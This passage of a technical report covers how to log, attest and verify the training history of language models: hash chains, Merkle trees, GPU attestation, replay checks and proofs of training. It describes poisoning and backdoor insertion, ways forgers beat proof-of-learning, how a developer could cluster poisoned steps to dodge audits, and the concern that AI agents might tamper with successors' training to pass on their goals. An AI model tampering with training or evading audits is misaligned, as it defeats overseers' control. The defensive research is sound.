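The old assistant can influence the release through both the fine-tuning answers and the grader. If the assistant turns out to have a dangerous flaw, deleting its answers and retraining the specialist removes only the first influence. The specialist's training log might include the grader's name and hash but not what the grader was trained on. Habits can spread through reused outputs in this way. For example, a fondness for goblins spread among one developer's models.

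The merge complicates the history further. If b, s and r are the weights of the base, specialist and release,

r = (b + s) / 2 = b + (s − b) / 2

so the release keeps half of each change that post-training made to the weights. Its behaviour need not lie halfway between the two, and no training step ever produced these exact weights. A log that ends with the specialist's last checkpoint therefore doesn't account for the released file.

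Reused weights are easier to detect afterwards than training text taken from another model. If the released model's weights are much closer to the base model's than unrelated weights would be, the two models almost certainly share a history. No equally simple comparison of weights shows that a model was trained on text from an older assistant, so finding that connection usually depends on records or on similarities in behaviour.

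Asynchronous training creates a similar graph within a single run. With a staleness limit of 4, version 101 of the specialist gets its starting weights from version 100, but its training text may come from any of versions 96 to 100. Each of those versions was trained on text from earlier ones. If every version is a separate node, the arrows always point forward in time, even when a developer later uses the finished model to write training data for its successor.

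## What to log and what attestation proves

Much of an elastic run's history can't be reconstructed afterwards. Nobody can tell from the final weights which generator had loaded which policy version, or what instructions a judge model had in a particular week. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand what to log, and anyone who relies on the log later needs a reason to believe it.

### A minimal record

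*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six things to record about a training run: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the chips, and details such as start and end times. Each describes the run as a whole. If the cluster changes size, some of these facts can differ from one step to the next, and reinforcement learning adds facts to record about every trajectory. The table gives a minimal record for such a run.

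| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hashes of all parent models | Which weights did the run start from, and which models wrote or graded its data? |
| Hashes of the code, settings and container (the program packaged with its libraries) | What software ran, and with what seeds and learning rate? |
| Data manifest, with the hash and source of every file | Which data could the run read, and where did the data come from? |
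| Step-to-data mapping | Which examples went into which step? |
| Number, grouping and type of machines at each step | In what order did the machines add up the gradients, and on what chips? |
| Every restart and abandoned branch | Which steps led to the release, and why did the others end? |
| Policy version for each part of a trajectory | Which weights wrote this text? |
| Grader version and exactly what the grader was shown | What did the grader judge? |
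| Reward, and whether the trainer used the trajectory | What did training reinforce? |
| Merge recipe | How did several checkpoints become one? |
| Hash of the released weights | Does this record belong to this file? |

The step-to-data mapping needs little space if the run uses a fixed data stream like Open-1B's, because the log only has to list exceptions, such as skipped batches. Reinforcement learning has no such stream, so its log has to list the trajectories in each batch.

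The log should record the grader's version and what input it received, because the same grader may give a different reward if it receives only the final answer instead of the whole trajectory, or if a long trajectory is cut off before the end. The merge recipe should list each checkpoint's hash and share, along with the program that combined them. If the developer releases the weights in several number formats, each file needs its own hash and a record of how it was converted.

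Developers who rent GPUs may have to trust the cloud company's claim about the chip type. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that checks this claim from inside an ordinary rented job. It measures small delays in the GPU's memory, which depend on the chip's design. The program distinguished different Blackwell chips with 100% accuracy. It also used 169 public network probes to place a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre.

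Two log entries from the example run might look like this, with shortened hashes. The first records the restart of fine-tuning on 48 workers.

```
entry          412
previous       sha256 7be1...
segment        sft-B, from step 501
starts from    sft-A, step 500, checkpoint sha256 c41d...
reason         cloud provider took machines back without warning
abandoned      sft-A, steps 501-537 (weights lost, log kept)
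software       code sha256 19aa..., container sha256 e07c...
data           manifest sha256 5d02..., next sequence 256,000
batch          512: 32 workers take 11 sequences, 16 take 10
machines       48 workers in 6 groups of 8, NVIDIA B200
learning rate  schedule unchanged
written by     scheduler service, key 7
```

The second describes one reinforcement learning trajectory.

```
trajectory     3,127 of 8,192 in the update from rl-A/105
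task           sha256 a3f0...
tokens         1-5,000 by rl-A/100; 5,001-8,000 by rl-A/102
content        text and probabilities, sha256 88b6...
grader         test runner 3.2, sha256 f21e...
grader saw     final code and test output, no reasoning;
               sha256 0c97...
reward         1 (group average 0.25)
used           yes
written by     reward service, key 12
```

An auditor could use the first entry to find that steps 501 to 537 ran twice, and to split step 501 across 48 workers as the original job did. An engineer tracing a recurring problem in the model's reasoning could learn from the second entry that the grader was never given the reasoning it rewarded. The label rl-A/105 means version 105 in segment rl-A.

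### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log is poor evidence if its keeper can quietly edit it. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 412, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 413. The editor could recompute entry 413 and everything after it, but the chain would then end in a different hash. An outsider who had noted the original final hash, which is only 32 bytes long, would detect the change.

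Chains are inconvenient for 81.9 million trajectories, because connecting one entry to the final hash means going through all the later ones. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four entries,

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the developer supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with these two values and compares it with the root, without seeing any other entry. Each update in the example uses 8,192 (2¹³) trajectories, so a proof contains 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. The roots of all 10,000 updates total 320 KB and can go into the main chain.

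Publishing a root commits the developer to the data without revealing it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds such a tree from its dataset, so changing a single label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. The developer can also publish the root in a public append-only log. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) uses a blockchain for this and stores only the root on it.

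The developer can still rewrite anything it has not yet committed to. It has the whole run to do this if it publishes a root only when it releases the model, but little time if it publishes one after every update. Early publication would defeat the batch-swapping forgery that Thudi and colleagues described, because the original batch's hash would already be public.

However, a commitment doesn't make the original record true. The developer could log a model's answers as written by doctors from the start, and publish the root within a second. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that its hash-chained training ledger establishes only that the records are intact, not that the training was computed correctly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for a training provider that commits to false evidence, so it has checkers recompute randomly chosen parts of the run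 afterwards.

A chain also can't reveal events that nobody entered, such as a day of extra fine-tuning on an unlisted machine. Checkpoint hashes help because each segment should start from weights whose hash is already in the log. Unlogged training between two segments would cause a mismatch, which the developer could hide only by recording a false hash.

### What the record takes to store

The table gives the storage needed for the example's reinforcement learning stage.

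| What the developer keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories, as token numbers | 655.4 billion × 4 bytes | 2.6 TB |
| The generator's probability for each token | 655.4 billion × 4 bytes | 2.6 TB |
| Policy versions, with three parts per trajectory | 81.9 million × 3 × 8 bytes | 2.0 GB |
| Hashes of the trajectories | 81.9 million × 32 bytes | 2.6 GB |
| Full training state every 100 steps | 100 × 1.2 to 1.6 TB | 120 to 160 TB |
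| Full training state at every step | 10,000 × 1.2 to 1.6 TB | 12,000 to 16,000 TB |

A full training state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 16 if the developer also keeps 16-bit copies of the weights and gradients. The probabilities are worth saving because the importance weights depend on them. The grader's input is mostly a copy of the trajectory, so the developer can save the grader's instructions once and note which parts of each trajectory were included with them.

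At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the text and probabilities would cost about $105 a month, and storing the states from every hundredth step would cost $2,400 to $3,200. Those are small sums for a company that can train a 100-billion-parameter model. Saving the state at every step would cost at least $240,000 a month. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider such a record, containing the weights, gradients and optimizer state for each step, and expect it to create major storage bottlenecks.

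The text is enough to find out what a model trained on. The saved states let checkers recompute steps, and each check takes more work when the states are further apart. In the example, recomputing one 100-step interval means processing 819,200 trajectories. Longer intervals may also force checkers to tolerate larger numerical differences, but they save storage. Su and colleagues cut storage for a Qwen3 model by a factor of 1,996 by keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step.

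To save space, *SciCheck* (2026) publishes one Merkle root per epoch and keeps only the parts of the run later drawn for checking, so it never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints. That may be enough for a single audit, but it discards material that someone investigating an incident a year later might need.

Making the record also slows training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) signs an entry for every step. To avoid saving or hashing all the weights, it multiplies each weight matrix by a small fixed matrix and hashes the much smaller result. With 1% of the steps replayed as a check, training a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

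### Privacy, trade secrets and retention

Trajectories may contain users' conversations or private code, and a company may regard its graders' instructions as trade secrets. Publishing only roots keeps this material out of public view. Within their logs, Chen and colleagues also replace each person's identity with its hash. This gives weak protection if the identifier is easy to guess, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* adds a secret random number before hashing, which prevents such guessing:

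c = H(value, r)

The developer gives r only to people who are entitled to check the entry.

Those people still have to see the content. Su and colleagues state that their method does not keep data private during a dispute, so a developer with valuable data would need a separate arrangement, such as letting the checker work on the developer's premises. Publishing roots can also reveal how many updates a run has made and how fast it is going. A developer can hide this by publishing one combined root at fixed times, but this lengthens the delay before each commitment.

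If someone asks the developer to delete a conversation, the developer can delete the text and its random number but keep the hash. The tree stays valid and auditors can still check every other entry, but nobody can recompute the update that used the conversation.

The sizes in the table suggest different retention periods, subject to legal requirements. The log and hashes take up a few gigabytes, so a developer can keep them indefinitely. The trajectories remain useful for as long as anyone uses the model or one derived from it, even if the developer has withdrawn the original. Saved training states become much less useful once the chips and software needed to rerun the steps are no longer available.

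### Who can write to the log

Hash chains protect old entries, but whoever writes a new entry decides what it contains. SLSA's *Build* grades software provenance partly on this point. At Level 1, a record exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps. The equivalent for training would be a separate service that signs events sent by the training program and adds them to the log. The program could then not change old entries or sign new ones.

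In Liu and Sharma's system, the signing software runs alongside the training program, on machines that the trainer controls. For speed, the practical version hides the software's keys and code by obfuscation, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or imitate either. They also describe a slower design that relies on cryptographic proof instead.

Elastic runs give saboteurs extra opportunities, because every restart loads a checkpoint that someone may have altered in storage. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview from the Open Source Security Foundation, the security engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who tampered with a checkpoint from another intern's job. The job restarted from it and produced a less accurate model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights change too often during training to have a stable hash to compare them with. But a saved checkpoint should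 stay the same until it is loaded, so the job can log its hash when saving the file and check it when loading the file. This works only if the people who can change the file can't also change the log.

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and regular rehashing to detect alterations. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation, and recording which model generated each synthetic example. They suggest planting examples that a data filter should catch, to test whether someone has sabotaged it. They accept that such measures slow staff down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

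Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about several kinds of insider. Engineers have direct access to the training pipeline, and executives can often override its security controls. AI agents might tamper with the training of their successors to pass on their own goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably could not do this but might soon be able to, and that the growing use of AI in AI research would give models ample opportunity.

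Agents should have their own credentials, so that the log separates an agent's changes from those of the engineer it works for. No agent should be able to approve its own change to a data pipeline or reach the signing service. In reinforcement learning, the graders and their logs should also be outside the environment where the model works, because the model often runs commands while the system is recording its rewards. The best protection against an executive who can override every internal control is a recent root hash of the log held by someone outside the company.

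### How far existing standards reach into training

Developers can sign a finished model using the existing format described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The format lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. Developers can sign through Sigstore, a free signing service that also records each signing in a public append-only log, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the accompanying software. NVIDIA signs the models on its hub, and Kaggle's software creates a signature with each upload. The signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show how the model was trained.

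As of July 2026, each signature file could hold only one claim. According to OpenSSF, a model that had gone through many transformations might therefore need tens of extra files. The working group was considering a single file with one signed claim per line, but someone could delete a line, such as one recording a poor evaluation result, without invalidating the other signatures. Signing a Merkle root of all the lines would expose the deletion.

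Model signing builds on in-toto, a general format for signed statements that link a claim to the hash of a file. Tan and colleagues propose using in-toto for all six of their training claims. An automatic gate would check these claims before a company used a model, and would admit, quarantine or block the model. They have not yet tested the proposal. They also observe that SLSA and Sigstore largely leave out where data comes from and how models evolve. Since in-toto accepts new kinds of claim, it could hold the minimal record above, but developers would first have to agree on the fields.

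C2PA, a standard best known for labelling the origin of images and video, can also be used to record how a model was trained. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lets developers give each checkpoint a signed record that lists the previous checkpoint and the training data. The record for a fine-tuned model lists its base model and fine-tuning dataset. This structure suits runs that restart, because the records for two branches can list the same parent. But developers may document only the final model if they don't intend to release the intermediate checkpoints, which would leave out abandoned branches. The guidance also covers the order of the data, which an attacker could manipulate to poison a model. It doesn't yet cover ensembles, in which several models produce an output together, and it doesn't cover text that a model generates during its own training.

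An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components, modelled on software companies' lists of the packages in their products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official support for the idea. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that software inventories should include AI models and their data, and the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a vision statement in 2025 and guidelines in 2026. Such an inventory could name the example model's base, old assistant and grader, but it would not normally show which steps used their output.

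Few companies seem to have combined these pieces. According to the abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, published by OpenSSF (2026), AI models are still outside the established provenance frameworks. The speakers combined existing tools for data lineage, signing and hardware attestation into one chain of custody for a working pipeline, which suggests that the main obstacle is integration rather than missing technology.

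### Attestation by the chip

All of these signatures can come from ordinary computers, whose administrators could alter the software that signs. Confidential computing uses the hardware to make this harder. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on a server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine whose memory it encrypts with keys that the server's operator doesn't have.
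2. The processor measures the software loaded at launch by hashing it, and signs the result.
3. The GPUs start in a confidential mode and produce signed reports of their own.
4. A remote checker verifies that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. The GPUs release their session keys only after this check succeeds.

The system also encrypts data as it moves between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another.

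Launch measurements don't cover checkpoints, datasets or trajectories that the measured program loads afterwards. To cover them, the program has to hash each file itself and include the hash in a signed report, or sign its log entries with a key that only it can use. An auditor who has examined the program can then conclude that it ran on a genuine chip, loaded that file and wrote that entry. The auditor still won't know who wrote the answers in the file, or whether another machine trained the weights further.

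When a machine joins mid-run, it should pass the same check before it receives any weights or contributes a gradient. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to attest a confidential virtual machine with one H200 GPU, compared with the roughly 50 seconds Google's demonstration spent waiting for a replacement worker. The run also needs a rule about which software to accept, because a replacement with a newer driver will produce a different measurement. The program that decides which machines may join needs attestation too. The log should include each new machine's report. Growing the example job from 48 workers back to 64, with eight GPUs in each server, would add two reports.

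Rollout generators are a weaker point, since many rented GPUs offer no manufacturer attestation. A developer could attest only the trainer and let other machines generate the text. The record would then reliably show which text the trainer used, but it would rely on the generator's unverified report for which policy version produced that text.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that confidential mode reduced training performance on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%, entirely because of encrypted communication between the GPUs. A well-configured system for running finished models lost 1% to 3%. They did not measure traffic between servers, which larger runs require. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current systems are typically unsuitable for large-scale training of the most powerful models.

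Confidential mode can also affect reproducibility. It blocks a feature that lets one GPU send data to several others at once, so some kernels switch to a different method. Software also times kernels to choose the fastest, and confidential mode makes those timings unreliable. Either change could alter the order in which numbers are added, so an auditor who reruns an attested step in ordinary mode might get different bits.

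*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found weaknesses in NVIDIA's protection itself. The system leaves some control data and timing information in unprotected memory, which in some cases might let an attacker manipulate operations as well as observe them. The design is also proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify.

Physical attacks have gone further. In TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and defeated the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. The attack also broke GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's attestation relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. Someone who extracts a processor's signing key can produce valid reports for software that the protected machine never ran. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not meant to prevent such physical attacks.

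That exclusion may be acceptable to a cloud customer, who mainly needs protection from remote attackers and curious administrators. It is a bigger problem for provenance, because the developer whose record needs checking may own the data centre and can open the servers. Tamper-evident enclosures would make it harder to hide that the servers had been opened. The AViD account also says attestation alone is probably insufficient against a state that controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside measurements, such as sensor readings of the chips' power use.

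## Checking a training record by replay or proof

A signed log shows only what its keeper wrote down, and attestation by a chip may fail if the developer can open the servers. Replay is a separate check. Anyone who has the checkpoint, batch and program said to have produced the next checkpoint can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Because of rounding, even an honest developer's results usually don't match the replay exactly, so most research on replay is about stopping a dishonest developer from passing off other discrepancies as rounding error.

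### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a complete procedure. One of their aims was to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief gets the final weights but not the intermediate ones, so the real owner can prove ownership by producing them. During training, the owner keeps:

1. the weights after every k steps;
2. a list of the examples in each batch, with their hash;
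3. the settings for each step, such as the learning rate.

At the end, the owner encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes or timestamps it. The verifier then does the following:

1. Check the starting weights. If the owner says they were random, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. If they came from a parent model, the parent needs a proof of its own.
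2. Measure the distance between each saved checkpoint and the next, and pick the Q largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each one, load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the k steps on the recorded batches, and call the result w′.
4. Accept the interval if ‖w′ₜ₊ₖ − wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ ε.

The second step saves computation. Honest training usually changes the model's weights a little at a time, while a forger who joins two unrelated stretches of training leaves a large change in the weights where they meet.

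The tolerance ε has to be larger than honest drift but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. Repeating a single step produced drift of about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches produced drift of about 96%. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced this to 57%, but it made the model less accurate and didn't help with a larger network. A verifier therefore has to restart from saved weights at short intervals. In these tests, saving every 390 steps was often enough.

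For post-trained models, the requirement that parents have proofs matters most. A chain of honest proofs passes only if every proof passes, so if each of five proofs has a 99% chance of passing, the chain has about a 95% chance.

### How forgers used the tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a history would cost at least as much as training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a group that includes all seven of the original authors, withdrew that claim. They analyse an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, in which the forger invents checkpoints along a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones. The forger also alters the training images until they produce almost no gradient, so training on them hardly moves the weights. If U(wₜ) is the result of k steps from an invented checkpoint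 wₜ, then

‖U(wₜ) − wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ ‖U(wₜ) − wₜ‖ + ‖wₜ − wₜ₊ₖ‖

The first term on the right is small because of the altered images, and the second is small because the invented checkpoints are close together. Each of the 780 intervals covers only 0.13% of the line. Zhang and colleagues had assumed a tolerance of 10%, which was more than enough.

Fang and colleagues found that this attack stopped working when they made the interval and tolerance ten times smaller. They then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. These exploited both the tolerance and the rule for choosing which intervals to check, because a forger who knows the rule can steer the verifier towards particular intervals. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how noise affects training. It is also unknown whether having the final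 weights makes it easier to invent a training path that leads to them.

A developer who wants to conceal training data has an advantage over a thief, because the developer has the real checkpoints and needs to falsify only a few batches, as in the forgery that Thudi and colleagues described. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the same weakness in disputes over whether a model was trained on someone's data. In such a dispute, a valid log might list other examples in place of the disputed ones.

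Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023 as a way to check the data used in training. A model usually fits examples better just after training on them, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint fits the batches logged shortly before it. This can expose a developer who swapped much of the dataset, but the test averages over many examples, so a few extra ones barely change the result. Su and colleagues tested a version of this check against an attacker who slightly changed the gradients to alter particular answers. The attack worked in 86% of cases, the same rate as with no check. They wrote this version themselves, so the finding applies more to this type of evidence than to the original system.

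Newer methods have replaced both of these. Some remove the drift, so any mismatch is evidence against the developer, and others measure the drift in much more detail. Both kinds also require the developer to commit to the record before anyone chooses what to check.

### Four ways of dealing with drift

**Recording rounding decisions.** *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the developer compute at a higher precision than the model needs and round the intermediate results. Two chips then usually get the same rounded number, but they can still disagree near a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 1.00499 and another gets 1.00501, rounding to two decimals gives 1.00 and 1.01. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. Both hash their checkpoints into Merkle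 trees and compare the trees to find the first step where they differ.

This method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image classifier and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. It can catch any deviation that changes the rounded numbers, as long as an auditor has the resources to repeat the training. The log is the largest overhead, because it has to cover the whole model even when training changes only a small part. In a comparison by Su and colleagues, the method needed 1,149 times as much storage as their own and 4.75 times as much extra computation.

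**Fixed-order arithmetic with a referee.** *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has a customer give the same job to two or more providers, who all use a library that adds numbers in the same order on any chip. If their final hashes agree, the customer accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee uses binary search to find the first step where the hashes differ, which takes 14 comparisons for 10,000 steps. A similar search within that step finds the first operation on which the providers disagree, and the referee recomputes only that operation.

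The customer gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, even if all the others collude. But at least two providers have to run the whole training job, and Badash and colleagues note that forcing a fixed order often slows training considerably. A second full run is unlikely for a model that takes months to train, although a referee could use the same search on a disputed segment.

**Emulating the GPU.** Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, emulates the GPU on the auditor's computer, which lets the developer keep its fast kernels. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its matrix units add numbers, so Hawkeye uses five tests to determine the order of addition, the precision of intermediate results, the direction of rounding, when the chip converts a result back to standard form, and how it handles numbers very close to zero.

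The first test finds which terms in a sum the chip adds together first. The program chooses a group of terms and makes them huge, with signs that cancel out, and makes all the other terms tiny. If the chip adds the huge terms to one another first, they cancel and the tiny ones survive. If it adds a tiny term before they cancel, rounding erases that term. The program repeats this for every possible group of terms.

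Hawkeye's program matched the chips bit for bit on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, across three generations of NVIDIA GPU and three number formats. The check requires an exact match, so a developer can't disguise a false matrix multiplication as numerical noise. The developer has essentially no extra work beyond stating which GPU it used. Hawkeye doesn't cover the rest of a training step, so an auditor also needs to know how the software split long sums and combined gradients across machines.

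An ordinary processor is also very slow for this purpose. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for one fine-tuning step of the example model. A processor that performs a trillion operations a second would need about 15 days for that step, even if emulation added no overhead. Emulation is therefore better suited to settling a dispute about one operation than to replaying whole steps of a large model.

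**Bounds on gradient differences.** Su and colleagues accept some drift but don't reduce it to a single distance, since a single distance can hide a large change in a few weights. Their system, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights because the update rule can shrink a suspicious change in a gradient before it reaches the weights.

1. Before the run, someone repeats a short stretch of honest training on several kinds of GPU and notes the largest gradient difference for each weight.
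2. These differences form a profile, which gives the size that 1%, 2%, 5% and so on of the weights stay below. Tripling the profile gives the permitted limits. A second profile does the same for relative differences.
3. The developer trains, saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root of all the saved states.
4. A random number that nobody could have predicted selects some intervals.
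5. Each member of a committee replays them, computes the gradient at both the replayed and the recorded end point, and votes to reject if the difference exceeds a limit anywhere in the profile.

Su and colleagues tried this on ten types of GPU with four models. One was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, in which they mostly trained a single matrix of 24.9 million weights. Even without tripling the limits, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. It caught every case of four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of the batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the inputs. The cheating steps typically exceeded the limits by a factor of 700 or more.

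They also tested an attacker who knows the limits and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as they allow. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B without any check, and none with OVIG. After 100 attacked steps, the typical push was about 1/70,000 of what the attacker needed. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, the attack would take about 7 million steps. The same attack always succeeded on Qwen3-4B against a distance check like the one in proof-of-learning when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

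OVIG increased computation by 14.3% when five committee members each replayed 5% of the run. The guarantee requires honest calibration, an honest majority on the committee and a developer who cares about losing its deposit. It doesn't cover direct tampering with the optimizer state. The limits come from experiments, so a large change in the model, training method or hardware could make them wrong.

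| Method | Extra work for the developer | Grounds for rejecting a step | Who must be honest or able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | Higher precision and a very large log | Any difference | An auditor who can repeat the training |
| Verde | Slower arithmetic | Any difference | One provider and the referee |
| Hawkeye | Almost none | Any difference in a matrix multiplication | An auditor who knows the chip and the order of operations |
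| OVIG | Saving and hashing states | A gradient difference beyond the limits | Most of the committee |

### Open-1B's run and audit

Open-1B is the fullest test of fixed-order arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn pretrained this 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. They used 48 H100 GPUs in six servers for 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training.

A typical step in the main phase took 28 seconds, of which about 6 went to hashing every worker's data, weights, optimizer state and gradients. An auditor who replays a step between two saved checkpoints needs these hashes to check the result, though they don't make the arithmetic reproducible. The hashing ran on the servers' CPUs, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the delay by moving it to the GPUs.

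Open-1B's arithmetic slowed training more than its hashing did. On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens per second. Open-1B's software processed 217,500 without hashing and 169,400 with it, 5.2 and 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. It reached around 5% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 26.6% for PyTorch. At PyTorch's rate, the whole run would have taken about four days.

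The slowdown also affected how the team trained the model. They did most of the calculations with 8-bit integers, because fixed-order arithmetic in the usual 16-bit format would have been about 1.6 times slower. They also trained on only a tenth as many tokens as the Allen Institute for AI used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten benchmark tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

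The slowdown from combining gradients across servers in a fixed order may grow with the size of the cluster. The fixed-order method took 13% longer than NVIDIA's standard software with two servers, and 3.5 times as long with six. The standard method sends each server a fraction of the data at a time, whereas the fixed-order method sends all of it in every round. The fixed-order method also needs extra rounds when the number of servers isn't a power of two, as will often happen in an elastic run.

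To audit a step, a volunteer downloads the data, the program and a checkpoint, replays the step on a single device and compares hashes. The program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. At the speed measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step in the main phase and about 2.4 years for the whole run. The team published a checkpoint every 100 steps, so checking a step just before the next checkpoint means replaying nearly 100 steps, which could take about a day.

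Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the run. If every step matches and each starts from the state where the previous one ended, the chain leads to a single final hash. The paper does not report how many steps outsiders have checked.

The audit covers only pretraining. The arithmetic library, RepOps, is proprietary, and both the original run and the replay use it, so an error in the library could appear in both and go unnoticed. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method because it develops a network for outsourced machine-learning work, which depends on such checks. Outsiders can still test the central claim by replaying steps on different chips.

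### How many steps to check

If a fraction f of the steps is false and an auditor checks k random steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Checking randomly chosen steps works well against a developer who cheats to save money. If 10% of the steps are false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if 1% are false, the same chance requires 299 checks.

Suppose instead that the example developer slips undeclared data into 10 of its 10,000 reinforcement learning steps, so f is 0.001.

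| Random steps checked | Share of the run | Chance of catching a poisoned step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 30% | 95% |

The formula allows the auditor to draw the same step twice. Without repeats, the auditor needs slightly fewer steps, about 2,600 for 95%. That is still a quarter of the run, and replaying them in a reasonable time requires a cluster comparable to the developer's.

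Checking intervals can lower an auditor's chance of finding poisoned steps. Suppose the developer saves its state every 100 steps and an auditor replays 5 of the 100 intervals. If the poisoned steps are in ten different intervals, the auditor has a 42% chance of hitting one. If they are all in the same interval, the chance is 5% for the same amount of computation, so a developer who understands the audit would put them all in one interval.

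Ten steps hold 81,920 trajectories, which may be more than an attacker needs. Donaghy and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models grow. Poisoning a larger run therefore takes a smaller share of its steps, which makes random checks less effective.

Penalties can compensate for weak detection, but only up to a point. In Su and colleagues' cost model, the provider must deposit about $493 if 5% of the run is replayed, and about $2,436 if 1% is replayed. Those sums are meant to deter someone who skips work to save on GPU time. If a backdoor is worth V to an attacker who has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be about 19V before the attack loses money on average, or $1.9 billion for a backdoor worth $100 million.

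An auditor can do better than chance by combining replay with a full reading of the log. Anyone who inserts data has to either list it in the log or record a false batch. Software can compare every listed batch with the declared dataset using a small fraction of the compute needed for training, so replay is needed only to find false batches. The auditor can replay all the steps around restarts, skipped batches and changes of staff or software, plus a random sample of the others, because the attacks on proof-of-learning showed that a developer can work around a fully predictable rule.

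### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the developer to show somebody its weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed certain rules, and it reveals nothing else about the secret numbers involved. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people often use the name for any succinct proof (one that is short and quick to check), even if it keeps nothing secret. Ideally, a proof of training should be succinct and also keep the weights and data secret.

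The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the step. The equations usually involve whole numbers, because expressing floating-point rounding as equations takes much more computation. Whole-number arithmetic eliminates drift, but the proof covers only a whole-number version of the training. If the developer trained in the usual way on GPUs, the proven weights will differ somewhat from the released ones.

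Proving training steps still takes far too long for large models. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest model with actual training steps proved is an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, the system that proved them, takes 882 seconds to prove one step, though checking the proof takes only 0.13 seconds. The example model has about 10,000 times as many parameters. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, each step would take about 100 days to prove, and the 954 fine-tuning steps would take over 260 years.

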